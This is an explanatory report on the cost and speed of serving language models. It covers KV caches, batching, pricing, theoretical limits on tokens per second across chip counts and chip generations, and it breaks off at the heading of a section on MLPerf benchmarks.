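# Trends in the cost and speed of machine-learning inference, and how to forecast future serving speed

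## How a language model is served, and what cost, throughput and latency measure

Inference means running a trained machine-learning model to answer requests. It happens every time somebody types a question into a chatbot or asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. Companies that run inference pay for chips by the hour and sell text by the unit. The price of that text and the speed at which it arrives have both changed a great deal since 2020.

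People who follow trends in inference cost and speed often confuse three quantities: the price of an answer of a given quality, which has fallen fast, the total output of a machine, and the speed at which text appears for a single user. An operator can multiply a machine's output a hundredfold by serving more people at once, without any user's text arriving sooner, so a trend in one of these quantities is poor evidence of a trend in the others.

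### Reading the prompt, writing the answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The model takes the tokens so far and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 250,000 entries according to *LLM inference speed of light* (2024). The serving software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts over. One run of the network's calculations is a forward pass. A 500-word answer comes to roughly 670 tokens, so it takes about 670 forward passes, and they have to happen in order because each one needs the token that the previous one produced. (There are tricks for guessing several tokens ahead and checking the guesses together, but ordinary generation goes one at a time.)

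The prompt is easier to process than the answer because all of its tokens are available at the start. The model processes them together in a phase called prefill, then generates the answer one token at a time in a phase called decode.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which the calculation for each token looks back over every earlier token. At each layer, the network computes two sets of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The key is used to score how relevant the token is to a later one, and the value carries its content forward. Neither changes once computed, so serving software keeps them all in memory, in the key-value cache or KV cache. Without the cache, every step would reprocess the whole text. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, the cache reduces the growth in work for generating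 n tokens from n² to n in the ordinary layers and from n³ to n² in the look-back calculation.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. Its size in bytes per token is 2 (one key and one value) × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, it needs about 131 kilobytes per token, and *Stream2LLM* (2026) puts the total for a 32,000-token request at about 4 gigabytes. For one user with a 128,000-token prompt on a 70-billion-parameter model, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) gives about 40 gigabytes.

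A model's parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that training has fixed. They sit in the chip's main memory, and the chip has to move them to its arithmetic units to use them. The small, fast memory next to those units holds only tens of megabytes, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. The chip therefore reads the entire model again for every decode step. For a single request, it uses each weight in only one multiplication and one addition per step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the arithmetic units as standing idle while data arrives.

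Like decode, prefill reads the model's weights from memory, but it uses each weight on hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens at once. Prefill speed is therefore usually limited by how fast the chip can calculate, while decode speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from its memory.

### Speed for one user and output for everybody

A serving system has two speeds, both measured in tokens per second, which can differ by a factor of hundreds. Serial speed is the rate at which a single request receives tokens while its answer is being written. Throughput is the rate at which the chip or system produces tokens for all its requests. Latency is waiting time, which can be measured as the time to first token, which is mostly prefill when prompts are long; the time per output token, which is one divided by the serial speed; or the time to the finished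 answer.

*How fast can an LLM go?* works through an example in which a model with about 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, runs on two Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Sixty-four users each send 1,024 tokens and get 1,024 back. Prefill takes 37 milliseconds for one prompt, and each decode step takes 12.75 milliseconds. Each answer therefore takes 0.037 + 1,024 × 0.01275 seconds, or about 13.1 seconds, nearly all of it decode. Each user receives 78 tokens per second, and the two chips together produce 64 times that, about 5,000 tokens per second.

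Speed figures published at different times may not be comparable, because the definitions change. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard*, a comparison of public AI services, measured tokens per second only after the first piece of the answer had arrived, which is close to serial speed. Since 3 November 2026, the company has divided the number of tokens by the full duration of the request, including the initial wait, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. A service that takes 5 seconds to start answering and then writes 500 tokens in another 5 seconds has an output speed of 100 tokens per second under the old definition and 50 under the new one.

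Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so their first token may arrive in a second and the first token of the answer a minute later. Artificial Analysis now reports a separate "time to first answer token" for this reason.

### Batching and the critical batch size

Since the chip must read the whole model for every step, it makes sense to use each reading for many requests. In batching, the system takes one token's worth of work from each request and runs it all through the same forward pass. The number of requests is the batch size.

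The simplest useful account of what batching does to speed and cost comes from Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. Suppose a model with N parameters, each p bytes long, runs on a single chip that performs C operations per second and reads B bytes per second. The batch size is b. In each pass the chip reads the weights once, which takes pN/B seconds. It also does two operations per weight for each request, which takes 2Nb/C seconds. Chips can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower job sets the pace:

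time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

Chip time per token, which is what the operator pays for, is this figure divided by b.

The first term has no b in it. As long as reading is the slower job, the operator can add requests and nobody's text slows down. That stops when the two terms are equal, at the critical batch size:

b* = pC / (2B)

N cancels out, so in this model the critical batch size b* depends on the chip and the number format but not on the language model's size. Batches smaller than b* raise the operator's cost per token without increasing speed, while larger ones slow down every user's text without lowering the cost per token. For Google's TPU v5e chip, How To Scale Your Model gives a critical batch size of 240 at 16 bits, or 120 with 8-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic.

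Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, runs on one H100. Erdil gives the chip's speed as 10¹⁵ operations per second, its memory bandwidth as 3.3 terabytes per second and its rental price as $2 an hour. The weights take up 16 gigabytes, so reading them takes 4.85 milliseconds, which allows about 206 tokens per second. A lone user would occupy the whole chip for that time for each token, at a cost of about $2.70 per million tokens. The arithmetic would take 16 microseconds, a third of one per cent of the time.

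The critical batch size is 2 × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 3.3 × 10¹²), or 303. In the ideal case, each user in a batch of 303 requests still gets about 206 tokens per second, the same serial speed as in a batch of one. Throughput rises to 62,500 tokens per second, and the cost falls three-hundredfold to 0.9 cents per million tokens.

It is also far too optimistic, and its largest omission is the KV cache. All requests can share the weights, but each has its own cache, and the chip must also read every cache at each step. How To Scale Your Model includes this reading time in its fuller formula, which changes the results even for short texts. The table gives each user's speed and the cost per million tokens, first without the cache and then with 1,000 tokens of context per request, at Llama 3.1 8B's 131 kilobytes per token.

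| Requests in the batch | Speed per user, no cache | Cost per million, no cache | Speed per user, with cache | Cost per million, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 tokens/s | $2.69 | 205 tokens/s | $2.72 |
| 32 | 206 tokens/s | $0.084 | 163 tokens/s | $0.106 |
| 100 | 206 tokens/s | $0.027 | 113 tokens/s | $0.049 |
| 303 | 206 tokens/s | $0.009 | 59 tokens/s | $0.031 |
| 606 | 103 tokens/s | $0.009 | does not fit in memory | – |

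The cache creates a trade-off between cost and speed, because each step towards cheaper tokens slows text generation for every user. Without the cache, there would be one best batch size and almost no trade-off. With it, the operator has to pick a point on the speed-cost frontier, which is the set of serving setups in which speed cannot rise unless the cost per token also rises. Reports that serving has become faster or cheaper are best judged by comparing these frontiers, since an operator can get either result by moving along the old one.

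Longer texts reduce the number of requests that fit in memory at once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights leave 64 for caches. At 32,000 tokens per request, that is room for about 15 caches, a twentieth of the critical batch. *How To Scale Your Model* gives a similar case with an older 13-billion-parameter Llama model on eight TPUs. At 8,192 tokens per request, the system runs out of memory beyond a batch of 16. Even with enough memory for a batch of 240, throughput would rise only from 788 to 964 tokens per second, because reading the caches would take up most of the time. Shrinking the cache fivefold by letting groups of attention heads share keys and values, as later Llama models do, would raise throughput at a batch of 240 to about 4,500 tokens per second.

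The example also assumes that the chip performs as advertised. Erdil supposes that in practice arithmetic reaches at most 70% of the official rate and memory reading at most 75%. Those limits alone would cut the 206 tokens per second to 155 and raise the best-case cost from 0.9 to about 1.3 cents. Real systems lose more to scheduling, starting each small program on the chip, and communication between chips. *How fast can an LLM go?* compared its theoretical figures with published benchmark results and found that most configurations reached between 20% and 50% of the ideal.

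Idle time may matter more than either. The chip's rent is $2 an hour regardless of demand. At 62,500 tokens per second, it would generate 225 million tokens an hour, at an ideal cost of 0.9 cents per million. If only 30 requests are in progress on average, the ideal cost rises to 9 cents per million.

The example also leaves out prompts, but this omission matters less because processing a 1,000-token prompt (prefill) needs about 16 milliseconds of arithmetic, while generating a 1,000-token answer takes nearly 5 seconds. Modern serving software splits long prompts into chunks and runs them in the same passes as other users' decode steps, which uses some of the arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle.

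Splitting a model across several chips can raise the speed above 206 tokens per second, because the chips read their parts of the model simultaneously. Adding more chips stops helping once the delay in passing results between them cancels the gain.

### Prices, costs and tasks

Providers quote prices in dollars per million tokens, at rates that depend on the kind of token. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 for input and $40 for output for the company's most capable generally available model. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices, noted the same two figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Output costs more because decoding uses the hardware less efficiently than prefill does, by a factor that Erdil estimates at three to five for short texts at practical speeds.

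A third rate applies to cached input. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation, the provider can keep the KV cache for that text and skip its prefill. vLLM, a popular serving program, splits the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens, computes a short fingerprint of each, and reuses the stored cache for any block whose fingerprint matches, as *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains. *Tutti* (2026) puts the saving at up to about 90% per token. Anthropic's discount for Fable 5.2 is larger, with cached input at $0.20 per million tokens against $8 for uncached input. At Fable 5.2's rates, a request with 100,000 input tokens, 90,000 of them cached, and 2,000 output tokens costs about 18 cents, excluding any charge for storing the cache. With nothing cached, it would cost 88 cents.

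A model's price also depends on the speed the buyer chooses. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, at $10 for input and $50 for output. Batch service, for jobs that can wait, cost half as much, and fast mode cost twice as much. (Ordinary requests are also batched, in the sense that they share forward passes.) Anthropic also charges double for a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly.

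Analysts often compare price lists by reducing each to a single blended price. A common choice has been the 3:1 blend, which weights three parts input to one part output. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech used it in their study of inference prices because it was then the standard on Artificial Analysis. For Fable 5.2, it gives $16 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* now specifies seven parts cached input, two parts fresh input and one part output, which gives $5.74 for the same price list. Joining an old series to a new one without adjusting for this change would make the price appear to fall by 64% even if the price list had stayed the same.

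None of these prices is the provider's cost. The $2-an-hour calculation covers only chip rental, and a provider may charge well above that or, for a promotion, below it. Gundlach and colleagues argue that prices for open models are the closest guide to cost, since anyone with chips can host them and competition should keep margins low. They use the lowest price among each model's hosts, partly because the companies that create open models often charge more than other hosts. This seems reasonable, though it depends on the market being as competitive as they hope. Erdil offers a rough check from 2024, when the fastest host using Nvidia chips sold Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens. That is over twenty times the ideal cost in the example above. But in Erdil's model, which accounts for limited demand and for several chips working together, the markup over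 chip rental appeared to be less than a factor of two.

For closed models there is no such check, and the price lists suggest that companies have some freedom in setting prices. OpenAI doubles its input price and raises its output price by half for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens, and the cost of reading a large KV cache would justify some extra charge. Anthropic charges the same rates at any prompt length. Epoch AI, a research institute that compared the two companies' response times on long prompts, cautioned that pricing need not reflect the underlying cost.

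The last distinction is between the cost of a token and the cost of a task. The cost of a task covers every token the model used to reach an answer, including long reasoning and failed attempts, with each kind of token charged at its own rate. Models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) reports that the same short prompt came to 16 tokens for GPT-6 Astra and 26 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. More importantly, models differ in how much text they produce before they finish. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had identical token prices of $10 and $50, but Willison relayed a finding by Artificial Analysis that Astra cost less than half as much per task on a set of coding jobs, for the same score.

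Artificial Analysis estimates a model's time per task by dividing the number of tokens it generates by its output speed, so a model that generates tokens twice as fast as another but needs twice as many takes the same time.

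## Theoretical models of how fast inference can go

Several researchers have estimated, from hardware specifications alone, how fast a model split across many chips can generate text. For models of about 70 billion parameters, their estimates range from 234 to about 2,100 tokens per second for one user. The estimates assume different chips, but most of the gap comes from differences in how long chips take to exchange a short message.

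### Dividing a matrix among chips

A forward pass is mostly a chain of matrix multiplications. Each layer of the network stores its weights in large grids, or matrices, and multiplies the list of numbers representing the current token by one matrix after another. These multiplications must happen in order because each uses the result of the one before, but many chips can share the work within a single multiplication. In 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt calculated how fast a forward pass could become if an operator split each multiplication across chips as far as possible.

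Steinhardt's example is multiplying by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for a batch of 256 requests. One A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip before the H100, takes about 25 microseconds. With four chips, each holds one square quarter of the matrix, receives the half of the input it needs, multiplies, and sends on its partial result to be summed. This takes about 6 microseconds of arithmetic, 6 of memory reading and 5 of network traffic. The three overlap, so the multiplication finishes about four times sooner.

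For a tile of m by m weights and a batch of b requests, at 2 bytes per number, each chip has this much to do:

- arithmetic: 2m²b operations
- memory traffic: 2m² + 4mb bytes
- network traffic: 4mb bytes

The arithmetic scales with the product of three lengths, while the traffic scales with the product of only two. Suppose the tiles are just large enough to keep the arithmetic units fully busy, and the operator then shrinks both m and b by a factor of k. Each chip now has 1/k³ of the arithmetic but 1/k² of the traffic. Traffic limits the speed, so the multiplication takes 1/k² as long. The arithmetic units are busy for only 1/k of that time, a fraction known as the chip's utilisation.

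On a fixed stock of chips, this replaces many slow streams of text with a few fast ones. Smaller tiles spread the model over k² times as many chips, which together handle 1/k as many requests at once because the batch is smaller. The total number of requests in progress therefore falls by a factor of k³, and each runs k² times as fast. If each request counts as a running copy of the model, one copy that is k² times as fast replaces k³ copies. With k = 2, one copy running four times as fast replaces eight, and the cost per token doubles. With k = 10, one copy running a hundred times as fast replaces a thousand, at ten times the cost per token.

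Steinhardt also estimated the starting point. Let C be a chip's operations per second, M its memory bandwidth, N the number of chips in a machine and B the machine's network bandwidth. When the network is the constraint, the shortest time for one multiplication at full utilisation is

8C²N / (B² (M − B/√N))

For machines with eight A100s (C = 312 trillion, M = 2 terabytes per second) and a fast network (B = 2 terabytes per second), this comes to 1.2 microseconds. Real chips reach perhaps 30% to 50% utilisation, and Steinhardt allowed about another 1.5 microseconds for network latency, which brings each multiplication to 4 or 5 microseconds. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, needs 160 of these multiplications in a row, so a pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds, or roughly 1,400 tokens per second for every user. The width of the matrices does not appear in the formula,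 so a wider model needs more chips (512 to 2,048 for typical widths in 2022) but no more time.

This estimate, on which Steinhardt later based a forecast for 2030, depends on some generous assumptions. One is that a batch can share all the heavy memory reading, which isn't true for long texts because of their KV caches. Another is that the network can carry 2 terabytes per second. Erdil gives 50 gigabytes per second in each direction for each of the eight network cards in an H100 machine, or 0.8 terabytes per second for all traffic in and out. With that figure, the formula gives 5.7 microseconds per multiplication instead of 1.2.

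The most important assumption concerns latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives. The 0.7-millisecond figure includes latency as a fixed amount, but the k² rule leaves it out. If a multiplication ideally takes 1.2 microseconds and latency adds 1.5, halving the tiles cuts the 1.2 to 0.3 but leaves the latency unchanged, so the multiplication becomes 1.5 times as fast rather than four times. In practice, latency grows when a matrix is spread over more chips, because more of them have to exchange results.

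### Waiting for other chips

Erdil starts from Steinhardt's argument that doubling the cost per token makes inference four times as fast, and asks why companies then do not serve models much faster than they do. In Erdil's model, the reason is that the waiting time grows with the number of chips.

After a tiled multiplication, each chip holds only part of each sum. The chips must exchange and add these partial sums before the next multiplication can begin, an operation called an all-reduce. In the simplest arrangement, R chips form a ring. Adding the partial sums takes R − 1 hops, and sending the totals to every chip takes another R − 1. Because the tiles are roughly square, each all-reduce involves only one row or column of the grid of chips, so R is about √n for a group of n chips. Erdil estimates that each hop takes 1 microsecond and counts four all-reduces per layer, one after each multiplication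 that has to happen in sequence. Two are in attention, the part of a layer that draws on earlier tokens, and two are in the feed-forward block that follows.

For a model with N parameters of p bytes each, L layers, r all-reduces per layer and hop time t, on n chips with memory bandwidth B, this gives

time per token = 2Lrt(√n − 1) + pN / (nB)

As the operator adds chips, the first term, communication time, grows and the second, weight-reading time, shrinks. Arithmetic does not slow inference down because the batch is at most the critical batch size. The sum of the two terms reaches a minimum at some finite number of chips, and spending more on the same hardware cannot reduce the time any further.

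Two quantities decide where the minimum lies. W = pN/B is the time one chip would take to read all the weights, and A = Lrt is the time for one hop in every all-reduce of a pass. Setting the derivative to zero gives

best number of chips = (W/A)^(2/3)

minimum time per token = 3A^(2/3) W^(1/3) − 2A

If W is smaller than A, a single chip is fastest.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so A is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 320 microseconds. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, which an H100 reads at 3.3 terabytes per second, so W is 42 milliseconds. W/A is about 133, so the best number of chips is 26. The minimum time is 4.3 milliseconds per token, or 234 tokens per second. The table gives the formula's results for other group sizes.

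| H100 chips | Weight reading | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 16 | 2.7 ms | 1.9 ms | 219 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 102 |

(The single-chip row is hypothetical because the weights do not fit in one H100.) The curve is quite flat near the top. Sixteen chips give 93% of the best speed, so a provider has little reason to use 26.

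At the optimum, communication takes more time than reading, so speeding up communication helps more. In this example, doubling the memory bandwidth raises the limit from 234 to about 308 tokens per second, while halving the hop time raises it to about 362. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. A comparison from 2024 provides a rough check. Groq's chips, which keep model weights in fast on-chip memory, read up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as much as an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and Groq's public service was two to three times as fast as the fastest host using Nvidia chips. The agreement is encouraging, but the two kinds of machine differ in much more than bandwidth.

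### The square-root rule for model size

For large models the −2A in the formula matters little, so the minimum time is roughly proportional to A^(2/3) × W^(1/3). W is proportional to the parameter count N, and A to the number of layers. Designers make bigger models both wider and deeper, and Erdil assumes that the number of layers grows as N^(1/4), which roughly fits the models DeepMind trained in its Chinchilla research. The minimum time then grows as N^(1/6) × N^(1/3) = N^(1/2), so a model with four times as many parameters should generate text half as fast. This rule applies to dense models, which use every weight to calculate every token.

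The main test uses PaLM, a family of dense Google models. Pope, Douglas and colleagues ran these models on up to 256 of Google's TPU v4 chips for *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), and Erdil takes the best times from the paper's chart of cost against latency.

| PaLM model | Best time per token | Square-root rule, starting from the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 ms | – |
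| 62 billion | 13 ms | 11.1 ms |
| 540 billion | 32 ms | 32.9 ms |

This seemingly excellent agreement rests on imprecise numbers. Pope and colleagues report a time per token for the largest model of 28.5 milliseconds with 8-bit weights and 36.9 with 16-bit weights, so 32 matches neither. Their low-latency setup for the 62-billion-parameter model, also with 8-bit weights, took 0.73 seconds for 64 tokens, or 11.4 milliseconds each. With 8-bit weights, the larger model therefore takes 2.5 times as long per token, while the rule gives 2.95. Pope and colleagues had also already noticed the approximate square-root relationship in their chart, so Erdil's derivation explains a known pattern rather than predicting a new one.

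The rule can also fail within Erdil's own model when an architecture departs from the assumed shape. Scaling from Llama 3 70B's 234 tokens per second, the rule gives 148 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 84 for PaLM 540B, close to the full formula's 148 and 86. For Llama 3 8B, however, the rule gives 692 and the formula gives 966. The formula's result is higher because Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, not the roughly 46 that fourth-root scaling from the 70B model would give, and fewer layers mean fewer waits. The rule is probably accurate to within about 20% between two dense models of ordinary proportions, but for anything else it makes sense to count the layers.

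### What the full model adds

The formula so far assumes short texts, dense models and a network that has latency but unlimited bandwidth. Erdil's full model drops all three assumptions and searches by computer for the best combination of chips and batch size.

Attention adds KV cache reads and some arithmetic, both in proportion to the length of the text. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a cache of about 360 kilobytes per token of context. At 100,000 tokens of context, generating each new token requires reading 36 gigabytes of cache. With more than seven requests in the batch, the caches are together larger than the model itself. Larger batches do not reduce the cache reading per token, which alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens at $2 an hour for an H100. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, and in Erdil's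 model it is roughly six times cheaper to run on long texts at low speeds.

DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. In such models, the feed-forward part of each layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. Arithmetic falls accordingly, but memory reading depends on the batch, since different requests need different experts. If each token uses a fraction 1/s of the experts and the choices are random, a batch of b requests uses on average

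1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

of them. DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of 256 experts, so s is 32. A single request reads about 3% of the expert weights, a batch of 32 reads 64%, and a batch of 128 reads 98%. A lone user therefore gets most of the benefit in speed, while in a large commercial batch the chips read nearly the whole model anyway and save only on arithmetic.

Accounting for network bandwidth changes the tradeoff between speed and cost. In the simple formula, the fastest setup costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest, a ratio Erdil calls unrealistic. With 100 requests per chip and a model width of 10,000, sending the data adds about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce. Unlike the time spent reading weights, this transfer time grows with every request in the batch. A provider that wants more speed therefore has to run batches well below the critical size, which leaves arithmetic units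 idle and raises the cost per token.

The full model also includes fixed delays, which lower the predicted speed. Starting each program on the chip takes about 4 microseconds. An all-reduce takes 6.8 microseconds before any hops, and crossing from one eight-chip machine to another adds more time. Under Erdil's formula, an all-reduce takes about 9 microseconds in a group of 8 chips and 19 in a group of 32 spread over four machines. The full model gives Llama 3 70B 152 tokens per second with 8-bit weights, which halve the data to be read, while the simple formula would give about 308.

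In 2024 the leading host of Llama 3 70B offered a better combination of speed and price than Erdil's model allowed, even assuming 8-bit weights. Erdil concludes that the host must have been using speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in one pass. Adding this to Erdil's model roughly halves the predicted time per token and brings its predictions into line with the host's performance. This explanation is plausible, and Erdil took the assumed success rate of the drafts from separate measurements. But Erdil also says that hosts may have had faster communication software than the model assumes, and the public data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

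### How providers choose a speed

To predict which point on the frontier a provider will pick, Erdil supposes that the value of a token to a customer grows with the speed v at which it arrives, as v^α, and that competition pushes every provider to the setup that maximises

v^α / price

At the best trade-off between speed and cost, increasing speed by 1% raises the cost per token by α%. If α is 3, a customer will pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed. The table gives Erdil's results for H100s at $2 an hour, with speculative decoding. Erdil calculates the maximum speeds without considering cost, using a batch of one request.

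| Model | Fastest possible | Speed at best value | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B (16-bit) | 199 tokens/s | 128 tokens/s | $0.54 | 23 | 197 |
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 189 tokens/s | 107 tokens/s | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 122 tokens/s | 61 tokens/s | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| GPT-4 (16-bit) | 106 tokens/s | 61 tokens/s | $4.53 | 100 | 213 |
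| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 215 tokens/s | 116 tokens/s | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |

Providers that followed this rule would serve at half to two-thirds of the maximum possible speed. The GPT-4 row is the least certain because OpenAI has not published the model's design, so the figures rely on an unofficial description from 2023.

The paper is inconsistent about the value of α. The text gives α ≈ 3 as the value that fits 2024 prices and speeds and that the table uses, but the table's caption gives 4. Two later tables are also labelled with different values, and comparing them doesn't show which is right. The α = 3 table lists Llama 3 70B at 16 bits at 69 tokens per second for 52 cents per million tokens, while the α = 4 table lists what appears to be the same setup at 83 tokens per second for 70 cents. A customer with an α of 3 should prefer the second offer, which is worth 1.74 times as much to them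 and costs 1.35 times as much. If both offers were on the same frontier, the first could not be the best choice for α = 3, so some other setting must differ between the tables. The value of α matters because doubling the speed would be worth eight times the price at α = 3 and sixteen times at α = 4.

Either value is also hard to reconcile with recent price lists. With α = 3, Anthropic's fast mode, at up to 2.5 times the speed, would be worth almost 16 times the standard price. Anthropic charges only double, so if α were 3 for every customer, nobody would buy the standard service. Presumably some customers care a great deal about speed and others, such as those running jobs overnight, hardly care at all. A single α fitted to hosts of open models in 2024 is best read as a description of that market.

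### Speed gains from one chip generation to the next

Erdil ran the full model for Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights on three successive Nvidia chips, using rental prices of $0.42 an hour for the V100, $1.50 for the A100 and $2.10 for the H100. Over a wide range of speeds, each generation gave about 25% more tokens per second at the same cost per token and needed about half as many chips. Top speeds rose somewhat less evenly, from 105 to 132 to 152 tokens per second. Nvidia released these chips between 2017 and 2022, so 25% per generation is about 9% a year.

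This modelled result is small compared with the figures in chip announcements, partly because memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that from 2012 to 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The cube-root rule then reduces the 17-fold bandwidth gain to a factor of about 2.6.

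Erdil left open whether newer chips would continue the pattern. The H100 has five stacks of memory, each rated at up to 0.8 terabytes per second according to Ma and Patterson's table, for a total of 4. Nvidia's Rubin chip of 2026 has eight stacks at 2 terabytes per second each, for a total of 16. Bandwidth therefore quadrupled over two generations. The cube root of four is 1.59, which works out to 26% per generation. The old rate would have continued almost exactly if the delay between chips had stayed the same, but the links between chips have changed too.

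### Racks of 72 linked chips

Erdil's full model assumes that fast links connect chips in groups of eight, with a slower network between machines. Since then, Nvidia has moved to racks such as the GB200 NVL72, in which fast links connect 72 chips. *LatentMoE* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts design, gives each chip's memory bandwidth as 8 terabytes per second and its link bandwidth as 900 gigabytes per second in each direction.

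The larger group removes much of the penalty for adding chips. In *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed the exchange in which chips send tokens to the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer and collect the results. With one token per chip, the round trip took between 16.6 and 17.8 microseconds whether 8 chips took part or 64. In *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of inference software, the start-up delay for each all-reduce likewise grows only weakly with the number of chips. In Erdil's simple formula, by contrast, the wait nearly quadruples between 8 chips and 64.

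If the delay per exchange hardly grows as chips are added, each extra chip within the rack still shortens the reading time, and speed levels off at a ceiling set by the fixed delay. As a rough example, suppose 64 of these chips share a 70-billion-parameter dense model with 8-bit weights, and each exchange takes 8 microseconds, about half of the measured round trip. Reading the weights takes 0.14 milliseconds. With Erdil's four exchanges per layer and 80 layers, communication takes 2.6 milliseconds, which gives about 370 tokens per second. With two exchanges per layer, as in KernelSight-LM, the speed is about 700 tokens per second. These numbers are only indicative, because Li and colleagues timed a different operation from an all-reduce. In both cases, reading takes a tenth of the time or less, so faster memory would barely help.

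A more optimistic model comes from Nvidia's own researchers. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, add up the same ingredients as Erdil:

time per token = max(arithmetic, memory reading) + waiting

For large groups of chips, they assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds. With 128 chips reading 4 terabytes per second each, the same total bandwidth as 64 GB200s, they get about 2,100 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, 776 for Llama 3.1 405B and 661 for DeepSeek-V3. Using 8 microseconds instead of 1.5 in their formula would cut the Llama 3 70B figure to about 490. They acknowledge that their results depend on this delay, and conclude that it has to be around 1 microsecond to avoid wasting memory bandwidth.

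Whether engineers can reach that target depends partly on software. On eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, the round trip took 17.4 microseconds with Li and colleagues' program and 47.9 with DeepEP, a widely used alternative. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) describes all-reduce programs for the 72-chip rack that aim for the lowest delay the hardware allows. But Li and colleagues cite a measurement of more than a microsecond for a single memory barrier, the step that makes one chip's data safely visible to another. That alone would use up most of the delay that Davies and colleagues allow. For hardware, Ma and Patterson propose networks with fewer hops, switches that add up partial sums as the data passes through, and memory with ten times the capacity so that a model needs fewer chips.

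Davies and colleagues also compared their model with more realistic figures, and it predicted much faster inference. For one multiplication from Llama 3.1 405B on an H100, it predicted 146 microseconds, but the measured time was 736, mostly because of software overhead. A detailed simulation of a commercial chip reached 463 tokens per second for the 70B model, compared with their prediction of 1,053, and 342 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 537. Their numbers are therefore better treated as upper limits than as expected speeds. Even these limits are well below 10,000 tokens per second, which they think would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

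In a benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, DeepSeek's own serving software runs its V4.1-Flash model at about 250 tokens per second per user, with 64 requests on each chip and speculative decoding. Because this setup is designed to serve many people cheaply, it doesn't test the theoretical maximum speed, but it shows how far below that maximum ordinary service can be.

Erdil's equations remain usable for such hardware, with new numbers. In *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026), for example, the method for choosing the number of chips carried over from the H100 to a GB300 rack nearly unchanged, but the formulas for how long each operation takes needed new terms for the chip's memory and arithmetic units. The 25% per generation and the best group size of 26 chips are results for the older machines and would need to be recalculated for newer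 ones.

Some simplifications would remain after that. Erdil assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts, but some experts receive more tokens than others. When Li and colleagues simulated strongly uneven demand with 1,024 tokens per chip, the busiest chip had up to 1.9 times an even share of the work, and the expert calculations slowed by 50% to 70%. Erdil's model also underestimates speed in one respect, because it has chips sit idle during an exchange when they could be fetching the next weights into on-chip memory. About 35 H100s together have enough on-chip memory to hold a whole layer of a 70-billion-parameter model.

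The equations also need inputs that outsiders often lack. An open model's layers, experts and cache size are public, but a closed model's architecture is not, and neither is the number of chips behind each request. A measured speed of 100 tokens per second could therefore come from a small model on a cheap setup or from a large model running near its maximum speed.

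## Controlled tests of chips and serving software

Engineers separate the effects of chips, software and model size by running open models on machines they control and changing one thing at a time. Most public results come from the benchmarks MLPerf Inference, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs about twice a year, and InferenceX, which the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis has updated continuously since October 2025.

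### MLPerf Inference

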